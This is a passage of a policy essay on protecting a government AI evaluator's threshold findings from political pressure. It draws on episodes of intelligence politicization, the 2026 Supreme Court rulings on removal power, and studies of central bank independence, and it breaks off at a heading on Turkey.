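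A president who has promised to win the AI race and faces doubts about it in Congress would meet both of Rovner's conditions. If leaders press hardest on findings that can sway the public, as his theory holds, publishing a state evaluator's findings may attract pressure as well as expose it. Rovner also argues that how a government organises its agencies matters little once the political stakes are high enough. But in all his American cases the president could dismiss the intelligence chief at will, so they don't show what stronger protection against dismissal would do.

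The 1967 dispute involved direct orders, which are the easiest kind of pressure to recognise and probably the rarest. Leaders can also choose analysts who already agree with them, or make clear which answer they want and rely on self-censorship. Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, notes that analysts who give way to such hints can tell themselves they were "merely persuaded". Curlee is a former CIA analyst who worked in the White House under Presidents Biden and Trump.

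Keeping analysts well away from politicians would not solve the problem of political pressure, because politicians would stop reading their work. According to *The Use and Abuse of Intelligence in the Public Square* (Warner, 2019), the political scientist Richard Betts defends presenting assessments in ways that engage policymakers' concerns, as long as policy never determines the judgment. For an AI evaluator, this would mean explaining what a test result implies for a decision the minister faces, without changing the result.

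Analysts can also slant their own work. From 1965 to 1970, CIA economists wrongly insisted that North Vietnam was not shipping arms through the Cambodian port of Sihanoukville. According to an internal CIA history cited by Warner, some of them were determined not to give the military an excuse to expand the war. An AI institute tends to recruit people who worry about AI, so ministers will suspect them of slanting their findings too, and that suspicion may occasionally be correct.

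### Team B and Soviet missiles, 1976

In the mid-1970s, critics of arms control complained, with good evidence, that American intelligence was underestimating the Soviet nuclear build-up. Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the University of Chicago, checked 51 official forecasts of Soviet missile and bomber numbers. Even the top of the forecast range exceeded the actual number in only nine cases.

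The president's board of outside intelligence advisers proposed in August 1975 that independent experts re-examine the secret data. William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, deflected the idea. His successor, George H. W. Bush, accepted it in 1976, when Ronald Reagan was challenging President Ford for the Republican nomination and attacking his policy of détente with Moscow. Rovner concludes that the White House approved the exercise as a gesture to conservatives. This politicization was strange because it made the estimate less favorable to the arms control agreements Ford still hoped to sign.

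The outsiders, known as Team B, worked in three panels. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) that the two technical panels had a useful exchange with the government's analysts. The third panel studied Soviet objectives. Its outside experts were all known hawks, and the committee found that its membership had "predetermined" the outcome. The agencies made matters worse by sending fairly junior specialists to debate them.

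This panel predicted that the Soviet Union would have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the Soviets built 235. When the panel found no evidence that they had deployed a new kind of submarine detection system, it took this as a sign that they might have deployed one in secret. An evaluator who reasons this way can never clear anyone, because finding nothing also raises suspicion.

Two senators on the committee defended Team B. Daniel Patrick Moynihan thought it reasonable to pick people who disagreed with the official view, since the purpose was to find out why that view had been wrong. Malcolm Wallop objected that the committee could not judge the quality of two estimates without asking which was correct.

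Later evidence partly answers Wallop. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, used Soviet archives to check American estimates of missile accuracy, measured as the distance from the target within which half the warheads land. For the newest Soviet missiles, analysts estimated about 470 metres before Team B and about 400 afterwards, but the real figure was 650 to 700. For the next generation, they estimated 220 to 280 metres, while Soviet planners expected 350 to 400. Wohlstetter was right that earlier forecasts had predicted too few missiles, but official analysts already overrated the missiles' accuracy before Team B, and their error grew afterwards.

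Podvig does not show that Team B caused all of the later error, and a CIA note from the time denied that pressure from Team B had shaped the 1976 estimate. The Senate committee also rejected press claims that the estimate had completely reversed.

A government that disliked a threshold finding could appoint its own Team B of people who think the danger is exaggerated. The committee's recommendation that future outside panels represent a broad range of opinion seems right. The success of the technical panels also suggests that a second team should repeat particular tests rather than give a general opinion on how dangerous the model is.

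### Iraq's weapons, 2002

In October 2002 the intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. After the 2003 invasion, inspectors found no biological stockpiles, no substantial chemical ones and no sign of a revived nuclear programme. In 2005 the WMD Commission, which President George W. Bush had appointed, called the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all of their judgments about Iraq's weapons.

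The commission called one of the errors "layering" in conclusions that OnTheIssues reprints. Analysts built one assessment on another without carrying forward the uncertainty in each. If a conclusion needs three independent assumptions, each 80% likely, the chance that all three hold is only 51%, but a reader who sees "likely" at every step may think the conclusion is likely too. An AI evaluator could easily make the same mistake when reasoning from a test score to an ability, and from the ability to an attack on a real power grid.

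The official inquiries found no evidence that the White House had pressed analysts to change their views. Republicans on the Senate Intelligence Committee pointed out in 2004 that no analyst had reported any pressure, while Democrats saw ample evidence of intimidation (Los Angeles Times' *Question of Pressure Splits Panel*). The WMD Commission agreed with the Republicans, but it recorded that two CIA analysts lost their positions for "causing waves" after they questioned an Iraqi defector codenamed Curveball, whose claims turned out to be fabricated. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) noted that this account came directly after the conclusion that nobody had politicized the intelligence.

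The timing also suggests pressure. Congress, not the White House, had asked for the estimate, and before it was finished Vice President Cheney had publicly said that Iraq had such weapons, as Arms Control Today's *IRAQ INTELLIGENCE FAILURES* points out. Analysts therefore already knew the government's answer. An earlier report, the Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004), says that the agencies' sudden change of view in 2002 "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence.

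The evidence probably doesn't support a stronger conclusion. Analysts also had an honest reason to fear underestimating Iraq again, because they had missed the extent of its nuclear work before the 1991 Gulf War. Still, investigators who mainly ask whether anyone applied pressure will rarely detect self-censorship, and they would have the same problem investigating whether an AI evaluator had softened a threshold finding.

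### Iran's nuclear programme, 2007

In a 2007 estimate, US intelligence analysts judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and with moderate confidence that Iran had not restarted it. Their government did not want this conclusion. President George W. Bush was trying to rally other countries against Iran at the time. He thought the evidence valid but felt that the wording exaggerated Iran's restraint. He expected the estimate to leak, so he ordered the release of its main judgments to limit the damage to his diplomacy.

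Bush had a point about the wording. A footnote defined "nuclear weapons program" as designing weapons and enriching uranium in secret. This excluded Iran's open enrichment, which could also bring it closer to a bomb. Many people would read the first sentence and miss the footnote. If an evaluator reports that a model has not crossed a threshold, readers could likewise overlook a narrow definition of the threshold.

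Warner reports that Bush later wondered whether the agencies had tried so hard to avoid repeating the Iraq mistake that they underestimated Iran. There is little evidence that this happened, although the rule from the swine flu and Boeing cases would predict it, since analysts who had just suffered for a false alarm would want stronger evidence before raising another. The episode is better proof that analysts can sometimes deliver bad news and see it published.

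### The dismissals of 2025 and the cuts of 2026

President Trump used the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law from 1798, to deport alleged members of the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua. He argued that Venezuela's government was directing the gang. The National Intelligence Council, the senior analysts who write the joint estimates, concluded that the government probably was not. Curlee had passed the question to the council. She said that the chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, asked the council's acting head to "rethink" the judgment, and that he refused.

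In May 2025 Gabbard fired the acting head, Mike Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Defense One's *US spy chief fires intelligence leaders who disputed Trump's Venezuela-gang claims* (2025) quotes a spokesperson as saying Gabbard was ending the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence. According to WOKV, her office also said the two had opposed Trump but gave no examples. The reported request, the refusal and the dismissals are much stronger evidence of punishment for a finding than anything that has come out about CAISI, although new administrations often replace senior officials.

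The evidence is thinner for the Defense Intelligence Agency. After American forces bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the agency produced a preliminary, "low confidence" assessment that the attack had done less damage than Trump claimed. *The Intelligence Community's Politicization* (Betts, 2025) describes how the administration repudiated the assessment after it reached the press. In August the Defense Secretary removed the agency's director, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, without a detailed public explanation. Curlee says outright that the administration fired Kruse over the damage assessments, but she cites no document or witness.

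In June 2026, Trump made Bill Pulte, a housing regulator with no intelligence experience, acting Director of National Intelligence. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New acting intel czar Bill Pulte starts trimming staff as Trump urged* (2026) reports that about 20 people had by then left the council or lost their posts there, including senior officers for Russia, China and Europe. Three former officials said the man who effectively led the council was on administrative leave.

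Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, denied there were mass firings. He said a handful of front-office staff were leaving and 45 or 50 career officers were returning to their home agencies. A source told CBS News that those affected had no tasks or outdated ones (*ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies*, 2026). Some critics of the cuts agree that the office was too big, and nobody has tied the cuts to a particular estimate. But Jay Clayton, who has since become director, is also Trump's AI czar, so the official responsible for the council now has a stake in America's lead in AI.

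In July the White House bypassed the analysts by releasing raw intelligence reports to support Trump's claim, which the agencies had jointly rejected, that China had interfered in the 2020 election. Curlee describes one three-page CIA note in the release that had no date, author or description of its sources. A government could bypass an AI evaluator in the same way by publishing one reassuring test score and withholding the evaluator's judgment of what it meant.

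### The safeguards adopted after Iraq

Congress passed a law in 2004 to make intelligence analysis more objective, and the Director of National Intelligence later issued written standards, now known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. Analysts must describe how good their sources are, separate evidence from assumptions, and consider other explanations. The standards may have helped in the Venezuelan case, where the council kept to its conclusion and the public eventually read it through an open records request, but they did not protect the two people who lost their jobs.

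The standards also constrain analysts more than their bosses. The CIA's director withdrew 19 finished reports on subjects such as white-nationalist terrorism, saying they did not meet standards of objectivity. Curlee, who thinks this was a pretext, wants Congress to require that every such withdrawal be explained in writing and reported to the intelligence committees. The same requirement would suit threshold findings, because it would let a minister overrule the evaluator but not do so secretly.

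Stated confidence levels force analysts to say how much they trust their evidence. The directive separates this from likelihood, and assigns a numerical range to each term for likelihood. For example, "likely" means 55% to 80% and "almost no chance" means 1% to 5%. In the worked example, society wanted a declaration whenever the probability of a crossing was above 5%, which on this scale is anything above "almost no chance". An AI evaluator could copy these rules directly, and an editor who changed "likely" to "possible" would then be changing a number, which colleagues would notice.

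Confidence labels don't make a judgment correct, though. The 2002 Iraq estimate expressed high confidence in some of its worst mistakes. An honest label can also hurt the analyst, since "low confidence" gives officials an easy reason to dismiss a finding such as the DIA's.

Agencies recorded dissents long before 2002, often in footnotes, and later rules gave dissents more protection. The Energy Department's analysts correctly doubted that Iraq wanted certain aluminium tubes for enriching uranium, but their dissent stayed classified while officials publicly cited the tubes as evidence. A dissent from a threshold finding would be most useful if it appeared wherever the finding did and identified the disputed test result. Otherwise a developer could quote the majority and omit the dissent of a tester who had watched the model break into a hardened system.

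The intelligence ombudsman is probably the weakest of these safeguards. Analysts can take complaints of bias to the ombudsman without going through their managers, but the ombudsman works inside the director's office, so an analyst complaining about the director must appeal to the director's subordinate. Curlee proposes giving the ombudsman the protections of an inspector general and a direct line to Congress.

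In 2015, analysts at US Central Command complained through an outside channel that their superiors were distorting reports on the war against Islamic State. The Pentagon's inspector general took up the case, according to War on the Rocks. In 2017 he did not substantiate the charge of falsification, but he found that many analysts believed their superiors were distorting the intelligence. An AI institute would need an investigator independent of its director and the ministry, ideally with access to every draft.

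### Where the comparison breaks down

A threshold finding might trigger a halt automatically, whereas an intelligence estimate only informs a choice. Johnson could ignore the 1964 estimates, and Trump could say of Gabbard's testimony on Iran, "I don't care what she said". If the law required a halt after every positive finding, a president would have to prevent the finding, change the law or accept the halt. An automatic halt could therefore put much more pressure on the evaluator than any of these analysts faced.

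Separating the finding from the halt order would relieve some of that pressure, since a president could overrule the evaluator openly instead of pressing it to change its finding. But it would also let the president ignore a correct warning. The current American arrangement tests neither design, because the NSA's threshold triggers only voluntary early access.

AI evaluators have a large advantage over intelligence analysts because their findings are easier to check. The CIA could not test Soviet missiles itself, and outsiders waited about thirty years for archival evidence of how accurate the missiles were. A second team with access to an AI model could repeat a disputed test within days. This should make a false result much riskier for whoever produced it.

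A ministry can also abuse retesting. If a dangerous model has a 20% chance of appearing safe in any one test, and the tests are independent, a ministry that asks for five tests has a 67% chance of getting at least one reassuring result. Evaluators could prevent this by fixing the number of tests in advance and reporting every result.

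## Whether US law can protect an evaluator's head from dismissal

Protecting an evaluator's head from dismissal should make the evaluator more willing to report a danger, as the earlier worked example showed, but that protection is now hard to provide under US law. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot stop the president from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and its reasoning would also apply to anyone with the power to order an AI company to halt. An official who only publishes findings might still qualify for protection, especially one who works for Congress.

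For-cause removal protection lets the president dismiss an official only for reasons stated in law, typically "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". American lawyers usually call an agency "independent" if its leaders have this protection, as Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence* explains. The president generally still chooses some or all of the leaders, but cannot fire them for reaching an unwelcome conclusion.

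### The cases before 2026

The Constitution provides for impeachment but mentions no other way of removing an official. The Supreme Court has spent a century deciding how far Congress can regulate other kinds of removal.

- *Myers v. United States* (1926). President Wilson fired a postmaster in Portland, Oregon, without getting the Senate's consent, as a statute required. The Court held that the president could remove executive officers without asking the Senate.
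- *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). President Roosevelt fired William Humphrey, a conservative member of the FTC, without giving any of the reasons in the statute. The Court held unanimously that Congress could protect the FTC's members, because their work resembled that of a legislature and a court.
- *Morrison v. Olson* (1988). A statute protected an independent counsel, a prosecutor who investigated senior officials, from dismissal without good cause. The Court allowed this because she was an "inferior officer" with limited duties and the president could still do his own job.
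- *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020). A law firm refused to give documents to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), arguing that the agency's single, protected director was unconstitutional. The Court agreed that the president must be able to dismiss the sole head of such an agency at will.
- *Collins v. Yellen* (2021). Shareholders of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac challenged the protected director of the agency that supervises both firms. The Court applied the *Seila Law* rule even though this agency had narrower powers.

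After *Collins*, Congress could no longer expect to protect a single director from dismissal by giving the agency a very small remit, such as evaluating a handful of AI developers. The obvious alternative was a commission, with several heads instead of one. Chief Justice Roberts and two colleagues had suggested in *Seila Law* that Congress could solve the CFPB's problem this way.

### *Trump v. Slaughter*

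In March 2025 President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the FTC. He told her that her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse her of neglect or misconduct. The Supreme Court upheld the dismissal six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) and overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

Roberts, writing for the majority, began with the sentence in the Constitution that gives "the executive Power" to one president. No president can carry out every law alone, so other officials act on his behalf. If he cannot dismiss them, Roberts argued, they can use his power against his wishes, and voters cannot hold him responsible for the result. He also relied on a 1789 debate in the first Congress, which in his view settled that the president has the power to remove officials. Roberts concluded that the FTC exercises executive power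 when it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies in its own hearings and sues them in federal court.

Justice Sotomayor, writing for the dissenters, answered that the 1789 debate was about whether the Senate had to consent to a dismissal, and that it did not settle whether Congress could limit the president's reasons for one. She cited scholars who agree, though they are broadly sympathetic to presidential power. Parliament had often restricted the English Crown's power to dismiss officials. Congress had been creating commissions like the FTC since 1887, and more than a dozen presidents had gone along with it. She also quoted the observation in *Humphrey's Executor* that nobody can rely on an official to stay independent of someone who can fire them at will. That observation applies to CAISI's director, who can be fired at will.

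The dissent seems to have the better account of 1789, but the majority's view is now the law. It is less clear how far that view extends. The majority declined to define the limits of executive power and did not rule on lower-ranking officers, civil servants or the judges of specialised courts such as the Tax Court. It also accepted that an agency that exercises "no part of the executive power" might keep its protection.

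Congress could make matters worse by trying and failing to protect a powerful evaluator from dismissal. When the Court strikes down a removal protection, it usually leaves the agency's other powers in place. A law meant to create an independent AI regulator could therefore leave the president in full control of its halt power. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, warned that presidents could now combine the powers of many agencies against a business out of favour. A company in Anthropic's position would have good reason to worry. Congress could reduce the risk by including a clause that ends the halt power if a court strikes down the removal protection.

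### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), decided the same day, however, the Supreme Court voted five to four to let Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, stay in office while she contests her dismissal. Trump had tried to fire her over alleged false statements on mortgage documents. Roberts and Justice Kavanaugh joined the three dissenters from *Slaughter* in the majority.

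Roberts based the difference on history. Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791 and the Second in 1816, and kept both largely out of the president's control. Private shareholders chose 20 of the Second Bank's 25 directors. The founders feared that even a suspicion of political interference would destroy confidence in the currency. Roberts concluded that the Federal Reserve continues this tradition, so its governors can have removal protection.

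An AI evaluator has no such historical precedent, but some of the Court's reasons would apply well to one. Roberts observed that governments often prefer short-term gains, and that a governor who feared dismissal on a pretext would keep that risk in mind when deciding "what to say and how to vote". The same is true of an evaluator deciding whether to write "meets" or "may be approaching" in a threshold finding. Sotomayor asked why the principle should stop at monetary policy, and the majority's answer is essentially that the early republic had central banks. That is a poor reason to think other experts need less protection, but it lets courts keep the exception narrow.

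Congress probably could not protect an AI regulator's head from dismissal by housing the regulator inside the Federal Reserve. The Supreme Court said in a footnote that it was not suggesting Congress could give the Fed new regulatory powers only distantly related to monetary policy.

*Cook* also gives some idea of how much protection a for-cause rule provides where it is valid. The alleged misconduct must be serious, and courts will consider how it relates to the governor's work and whether it shows real unfitness or is an excuse to find a "more congenial" replacement. The governor must receive an explanation of the evidence and a chance to respond, and a social media post demanding Cook's resignation did not meet that requirement. But the president can try again using the proper procedure, and the Court did not decide whether the mortgage allegations would justify removing Cook.

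### A single head or a commission with the power to halt

A single official who could issue halt orders would have no protection from dismissal. The Supreme Court held that an agency exercises executive power when it enforces a law against private parties, and issuing a halt order is a clear example. A fixed term would not help, because without removal protection it only limits how long the official may serve. The Senate could still refuse to confirm a more compliant successor, though presidents can often appoint an acting head in the meantime.

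Congress probably could not save the protection by putting the evaluator under a cabinet secretary. *Morrison* allowed protection for an inferior officer, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes this exception as covering officers with limited duties and no authority over policy or administration. Someone who can stop the country's leading AI company hardly fits that description. The secretary would also answer to the president and could probably overrule the evaluator's order.

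It is unclear whether the exception will survive. The Congressional Research Service thinks *Slaughter* may have called it into question, and Sotomayor saw little in the majority's reasoning that would limit it to the most senior officers. At the hearing, the government's lawyer did not deny that the reasoning extends to lower-ranking officers. The majority did not address this, so protection for a junior evaluator remains valid for now but could fail in the next case.

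Commissioners who could order a halt would also lose their protection from dismissal, since the FTC was the model for such bodies. Congress could still control how a commission makes decisions by requiring a quorum (a minimum number of members present) or more than a simple majority for important votes. On a commission split between the parties, a large enough majority would need at least one vote from outside the president's party.

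A president could defeat the second rule by firing every commissioner from the other party. When the Court ruled, the FTC had only two members left, both Republicans. Both rules also make it harder for a commission to act, which would suit a government protecting its national champion. The president could dismiss enough commissioners to break the quorum and leave their seats empty, so that nobody could declare a crossing. The rules would be more useful to a disfavoured company, because they would make it harder for the government to push through a trumped-up finding.

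If developers needed the commission's approval before training or releasing a model, a missing quorum would hold up the champion too, and the president would have a reason to keep the seats filled. This is another advantage of licensing over a power to halt, at least for an evaluator that may come under pressure to do nothing.

Congress could also have a tribunal, rather than the regulator, decide whether a model crossed the threshold. In *Wiener v. United States* (1958), the Court protected members of a commission that only settled war claims from dismissal, and *Slaughter* did not change the protection of Tax Court judges. Sotomayor doubted that *Wiener* was still safe, because it rested on *Humphrey's Executor*. A tribunal that ruled on halts would also resemble the FTC's in-house hearings, which the *Slaughter* majority called executive.

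### A body that only publishes findings

The majority left more room for a body that tests models and publishes what it finds but cannot give orders. Roberts cited *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), in which the Court contrasted the power to sue people with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may simply help Congress to legislate. He gave the Boy Scouts, a florists' society and Georgetown University as examples of bodies that Congress had chartered without giving them executive power, but these offer little guidance for designing a safety institute.

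Sotomayor read the ruling more broadly. She listed the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical disasters, among the agencies that would probably come under full presidential control. The board recommends safety improvements but cannot fine companies or shut down plants, so it is much more like an evaluator that publishes findings than the FTC is. A court could reasonably rule either way on such a body.

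Protection would depend heavily on the details of the law. CAISI could not qualify while it is part of the Commerce Department, because the exception covered only agencies with "no place in the executive department". A power to compel developers to hand over their models would also weaken the case for protection, since Roberts described the FTC's powers to investigate and prosecute as executive. Congress might therefore have to choose between an evaluator that can demand access to models and one whose head is hard to fire.

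Making a halt automatic would probably defeat the protection. *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) concerned a law under which the Comptroller General, who runs Congress's audit office, reported how much the government had to cut from its budget. The president had to make exactly those cuts. The Court decided that writing this report was an exercise of executive power. A threshold finding that triggered a halt in the same way would probably be an exercise of executive power too, even if the evaluator never signed an order.

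The evaluator would therefore have its best legal chance of protection if it reported findings without the power to order a halt. But someone else would then have to decide what to do about a dangerous model.

### An office of Congress

*Bowsher* also limits what an evaluator belonging to Congress could do. Congress can remove the Comptroller General for stated reasons by joint resolution, and the Court held that an official whom Congress can remove cannot carry out the laws. The Comptroller General can still audit, investigate and report, and the president cannot dismiss him. In *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court confirmed that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its work.

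An evaluator in Congress could therefore publish threshold findings without fear of the president, but it could not issue halt orders or have its findings trigger them automatically. If the president ignored a warning, Congress would have to hold hearings, withhold money or pass a law, which the president could veto.

How the head is appointed would matter as much as where Congress puts the office. In May 2025, President Trump dismissed the Librarian of Congress, a presidential appointee with no legal protection from removal. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of proposed laws, would be a better model because the leaders of the two chambers appoint its director without the president's involvement.

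But either chamber can remove the CBO's director by a simple vote. If an AI evaluator's head could be removed the same way, the president's party would need to control only one chamber to dismiss a head who had embarrassed a company the president favoured. Congress can also cut an evaluator's budget, which is how it closed its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Roberts argued more generally that freeing independent agencies from the president often makes them more obedient to Congress.

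The main legal uncertainty is whether the office could compel access to models. Congress can demand information that it needs for legislation, but regular compulsory testing of unreleased models would look much more like regulation. If the courts saw it that way, the office would depend on developers to grant access voluntarily, as CAISI does now.

### A research centre under contract

The government could instead pay an outside organisation to do the testing. It already funds dozens of research centres that private organisations run under long-term contracts, including several that RAND, a non-profit research institute, runs for the Defense Department. The organisation's board appoints and dismisses the head of such a centre. The president has no legal power to fire the head, even after *Slaughter*, because the head is a private employee rather than a government officer.

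The government can still end the contract. Federal contracts normally let an agency end them when it decides that doing so is in the government's interest, and agreements for these centres run for at most five years before review. A contract can also give the agency control over what the centre publishes. The head might keep the job while the centre loses its funding, its access to models or its right to publish.

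The First Amendment's guarantee of free speech might give the centre some protection. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that a government generally cannot end a contract to punish a contractor for speaking about public issues. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), it held that public employees have no such protection for what they say as part of their official duties. The government would be paying the centre to write threshold findings, so government lawyers would argue that *Garcetti* should apply. The centre's lawyers would reply that its staff are not public employees.

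A private centre also could not issue a halt order. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Court refused to let private coal producers set binding rules for their competitors. In 2025 it allowed a private company to help the Federal Communications Commission run a subsidy programme, because the commission kept the final say. A research centre could probably advise on a halt in the same way. The legal question would be whether the agency made the decision itself or only signed what the centre had written.

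### Career staff

Career staff write most of the tests and much of the wording, and some of them have more protection than their director. An agency can normally dismiss a career civil servant only for a reason connected with the quality of the service. It must give the employee notice and listen to a reply, and the employee can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. New employees, who would include almost everyone at a newly created institute, generally have few of these rights for the first year or two.

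The law makes an exception for confidential jobs that involve making or promoting policy. Gorsuch noted in *Slaughter* that a 2026 regulation extended this exception to "tens of thousands" more positions. A technician who runs a hacking test does not make policy in any ordinary sense, but the government might say that someone who decides how to word a threshold finding does. If so, the people with the most influence over the wording would be the easiest to dismiss.

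Jones Day (2026), a law firm, notes that *Slaughter* did not directly address civil servants but could be used to argue against their protection. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the wording was broad enough to give the president direct control over virtually all federal employees. That is a prediction, and the existing protections remain in force unless a court or Congress removes them. But Sotomayor lists the appeals board among the agencies likely to lose their independence, so a tester fired over a finding might soon have to appeal to board members whom the president could also fire.

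### Who should answer for a halt

Stopping a leading AI company could wipe out savings, delay useful research and let a rival country take the lead. Supporters of *Slaughter* think voters should be able to remove whoever makes such a decision. Caruso (2026), in *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*, objects that officials protected from dismissal at agencies such as the FTC could set policy and bring cases with "no meaningful check on their power".

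The argument against protecting an evaluator's head from dismissal is stronger than the usual complaint about unelected bureaucrats suggests, because expertise cannot determine when to halt a model. Tests can help an evaluator estimate how likely a model is to be dangerous, but they cannot settle how much risk is worth taking to stay ahead of China. People with equal knowledge of AI will disagree about this, and a testing institute's staff have no better claim to decide it than anyone else. If they chose badly and nobody could dismiss them, the country might have to live with their judgment for years.

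An independent regulator would also let a president who wanted to halt a company, or to leave a dangerous one alone, shift the blame to the regulator. At the Constitutional Convention in 1787, Charles Pinckney warned that a president with a weak council would "shelter himself under their sanction".

Sotomayor replied that voters also value stability and impartiality, and that presidents can influence protected agencies in other ways. For example, they often choose the chair and can use the budget process. Presidential control also doesn't guarantee accountability. The officials who shut down Anthropic's models in June 2026 all answered to the president, but without knowing their reasoning, voters had little basis for deciding whether he deserved blame.

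The case for elected control is therefore strong for the halt order and much weaker for the threshold finding. Voters cannot judge a president's decision to let a model run if he can fire the evaluator for reporting that it is dangerous. With an independent finding, they could see what the president knew and what he did about it. The finding would not be perfectly separate from the decision, because an evaluator still has to interpret vaguely worded thresholds, but Congress could define the terms in advance.

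## What central banks show about legal independence

American law may not allow Congress to protect the head of an AI regulator from dismissal, but other countries can still promise such protection, and Congress can promise it to the head of an office within the legislative branch. Central banks, which set interest rates, offer the best evidence of how well such protection works when a government comes to resent it. Their laws are public, their governors' terms are on record, and researchers can compare inflation across countries and decades.

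### Why governments gave up control of interest rates

Lower interest rates encourage people to borrow and spend within months, but most of the resulting inflation comes later, so a government facing an election is tempted to cut rates too far. The economists Robert Barro and David Gordon showed in 1983 that a government can do this and gain nothing, as Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell recount in *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence* (2026).

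A simple version of the argument runs as follows. Let π be inflation and πᵉ the inflation people expected when they agreed their wages and prices. Each point of surprise inflation, π − πᵉ, raises output and is worth b to the government. Inflation itself costs the government ½cπ². Once wages are fixed, the government chooses π to minimise ½cπ² − b(π − πᵉ), which gives

π = b / c

The result is the same whatever people expected. They can predict it, so they ask for higher wages from the start and are not surprised. If b is 4 and c is 1, the country has 4% inflation and no extra output. Promising zero inflation would not help, because everyone knows the government would want to break the promise later. In 1985 Kenneth Rogoff proposed giving the decision to a central banker who cares more about stable prices than society does, which in this version means a smaller b or a larger c. Many countries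 passed laws along these lines between the late 1980s and the early 2000s.

A promise to halt any AI developer that crosses a pause threshold has a similar weakness. The promise is easy for the government to make in advance, but once the national champion has built the model, enforcing it would mean giving up a lead over a rival country to avoid a harm that may never come. Developers who expect the government to relent have less reason to stay below the threshold.

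### Laws and governors in 72 countries

Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, scored the central bank laws of up to 72 countries between 1950 and 1989. They used 16 criteria, such as who can dismiss the governor and how much the bank may lend to the government, and combined the scores into an index from 0 to 1. They also counted how often governors changed and sent a questionnaire to specialists, which gave usable answers for 23 countries.

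In the 21 industrial countries, a higher score for legal independence went with lower inflation. In the 51 developing countries it did not, although their laws were about as strong, with a median score of roughly a third in both groups. How often governors changed did predict inflation in the developing countries. Argentina's law gave its governor a four-year term, but by tradition governors offered to resign whenever the government or the finance minister changed, and they lasted about a year on average.

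In industrial countries, limits on lending to the government accounted for the whole effect of legal independence. Rules on the governor's appointment, term and dismissal made no significant difference there, though the data may be too coarse to detect one. The result makes sense because a lending limit forbids what the government wants, while a dismissal rule only protects the person who has to refuse. An AI evaluator might similarly gain more from a ban on ministers editing its findings than from job security for its director.

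Turnover is an imperfect measure too, since an obedient governor may stay for decades. Cukierman and colleagues suspected that independence suffers seriously when governors are replaced more often than about every four or five years, because they then serve shorter terms than the politicians above them. CAISI lost two directors in three months of 2026, though it is a new office and its turnover may slow.

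### Pressure that leaves the law unchanged

In *Political Pressure on Central Banks*, Binder (2021) measured pressure more directly. She recorded each mention of political pressure in business analysts' regular country reports, which covered 118 central banks from 2010 to 2018, and whether the bank gave in. About 10% of the banks faced pressure in an average year, nearly always for looser policy.

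Central banks with strong legal protection faced political pressure no less often than others, according to Binder's *De Facto and De Jure Central Bank Independence* (2024), although pressure was less common in countries with strong checks and balances. Inflation tended to rise after pressure even when the bank reportedly resisted. Binder suggests that people may have begun to doubt that the bank would keep resisting. Similarly, if an AI evaluator had a public dispute with a minister, people might not believe its honest finding that a model was safe.

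Bolhuis and colleagues studied 132 changes of governor at 28 central banks between 2000 and 2024, using news coverage to judge which were politically motivated. After the political changes, interest rates fell and inflation rose, but economic growth picked up for a while. Where political changes were the norm, forecasters expected long-term inflation more than two percentage points above the bank's target. Legal independence showed no such relationship with expectations.

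Drechsel (2026), in *Political Pressure on the Fed*, searched US presidents' daily schedules from 1933 to 2016 and found more than 800 meetings and calls with officials of the Federal Reserve (the Fed). Nixon had 160 and Clinton six. A president may simply want advice in a recession, so Drechsel built his estimate around late 1971, when Nixon wanted lower interest rates before the 1972 election and spoke to the Fed's chair, Arthur Burns, 17 times in each of two successive quarters. He estimates that half as much pressure as Nixon's, kept up for six months, raises prices by a total of about 7% over the following decade. He finds little sign of gains in output or employment.

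These two studies differ on whether a politician gets anything in return for the inflation. They cover different countries and different kinds of interference, so both could be right.

Cause and effect are hard to prove with any of this evidence. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* points out that countries that already dislike inflation may be the ones that create independent central banks. Inflation can also lead to governors losing their jobs. Cukierman and colleagues found that high inflation in one decade predicted more turnover in the next, and that high turnover predicted more inflation. Binder's analysts would have missed pressure applied quietly.

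Drechsel's method assumes that pressure raises prices at first, so his evidence concerns how much they rise and for how long. Nixon also ended the dollar's link to gold in 1971, which could have caused inflation by itself. To test for this, Drechsel estimated a general inflationary shock for 1971 without the data on presidential contacts and found that prices rose only briefly. When he included President Johnson's pressure on the Fed in the 1960s, the results were similar to the main estimate.

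The exact figures therefore deserve limited trust. The broader pattern is more convincing because researchers using quite different methods keep finding that how a government treats its central bank predicts inflation better than the law does, at least outside rich countries.

### Turkey

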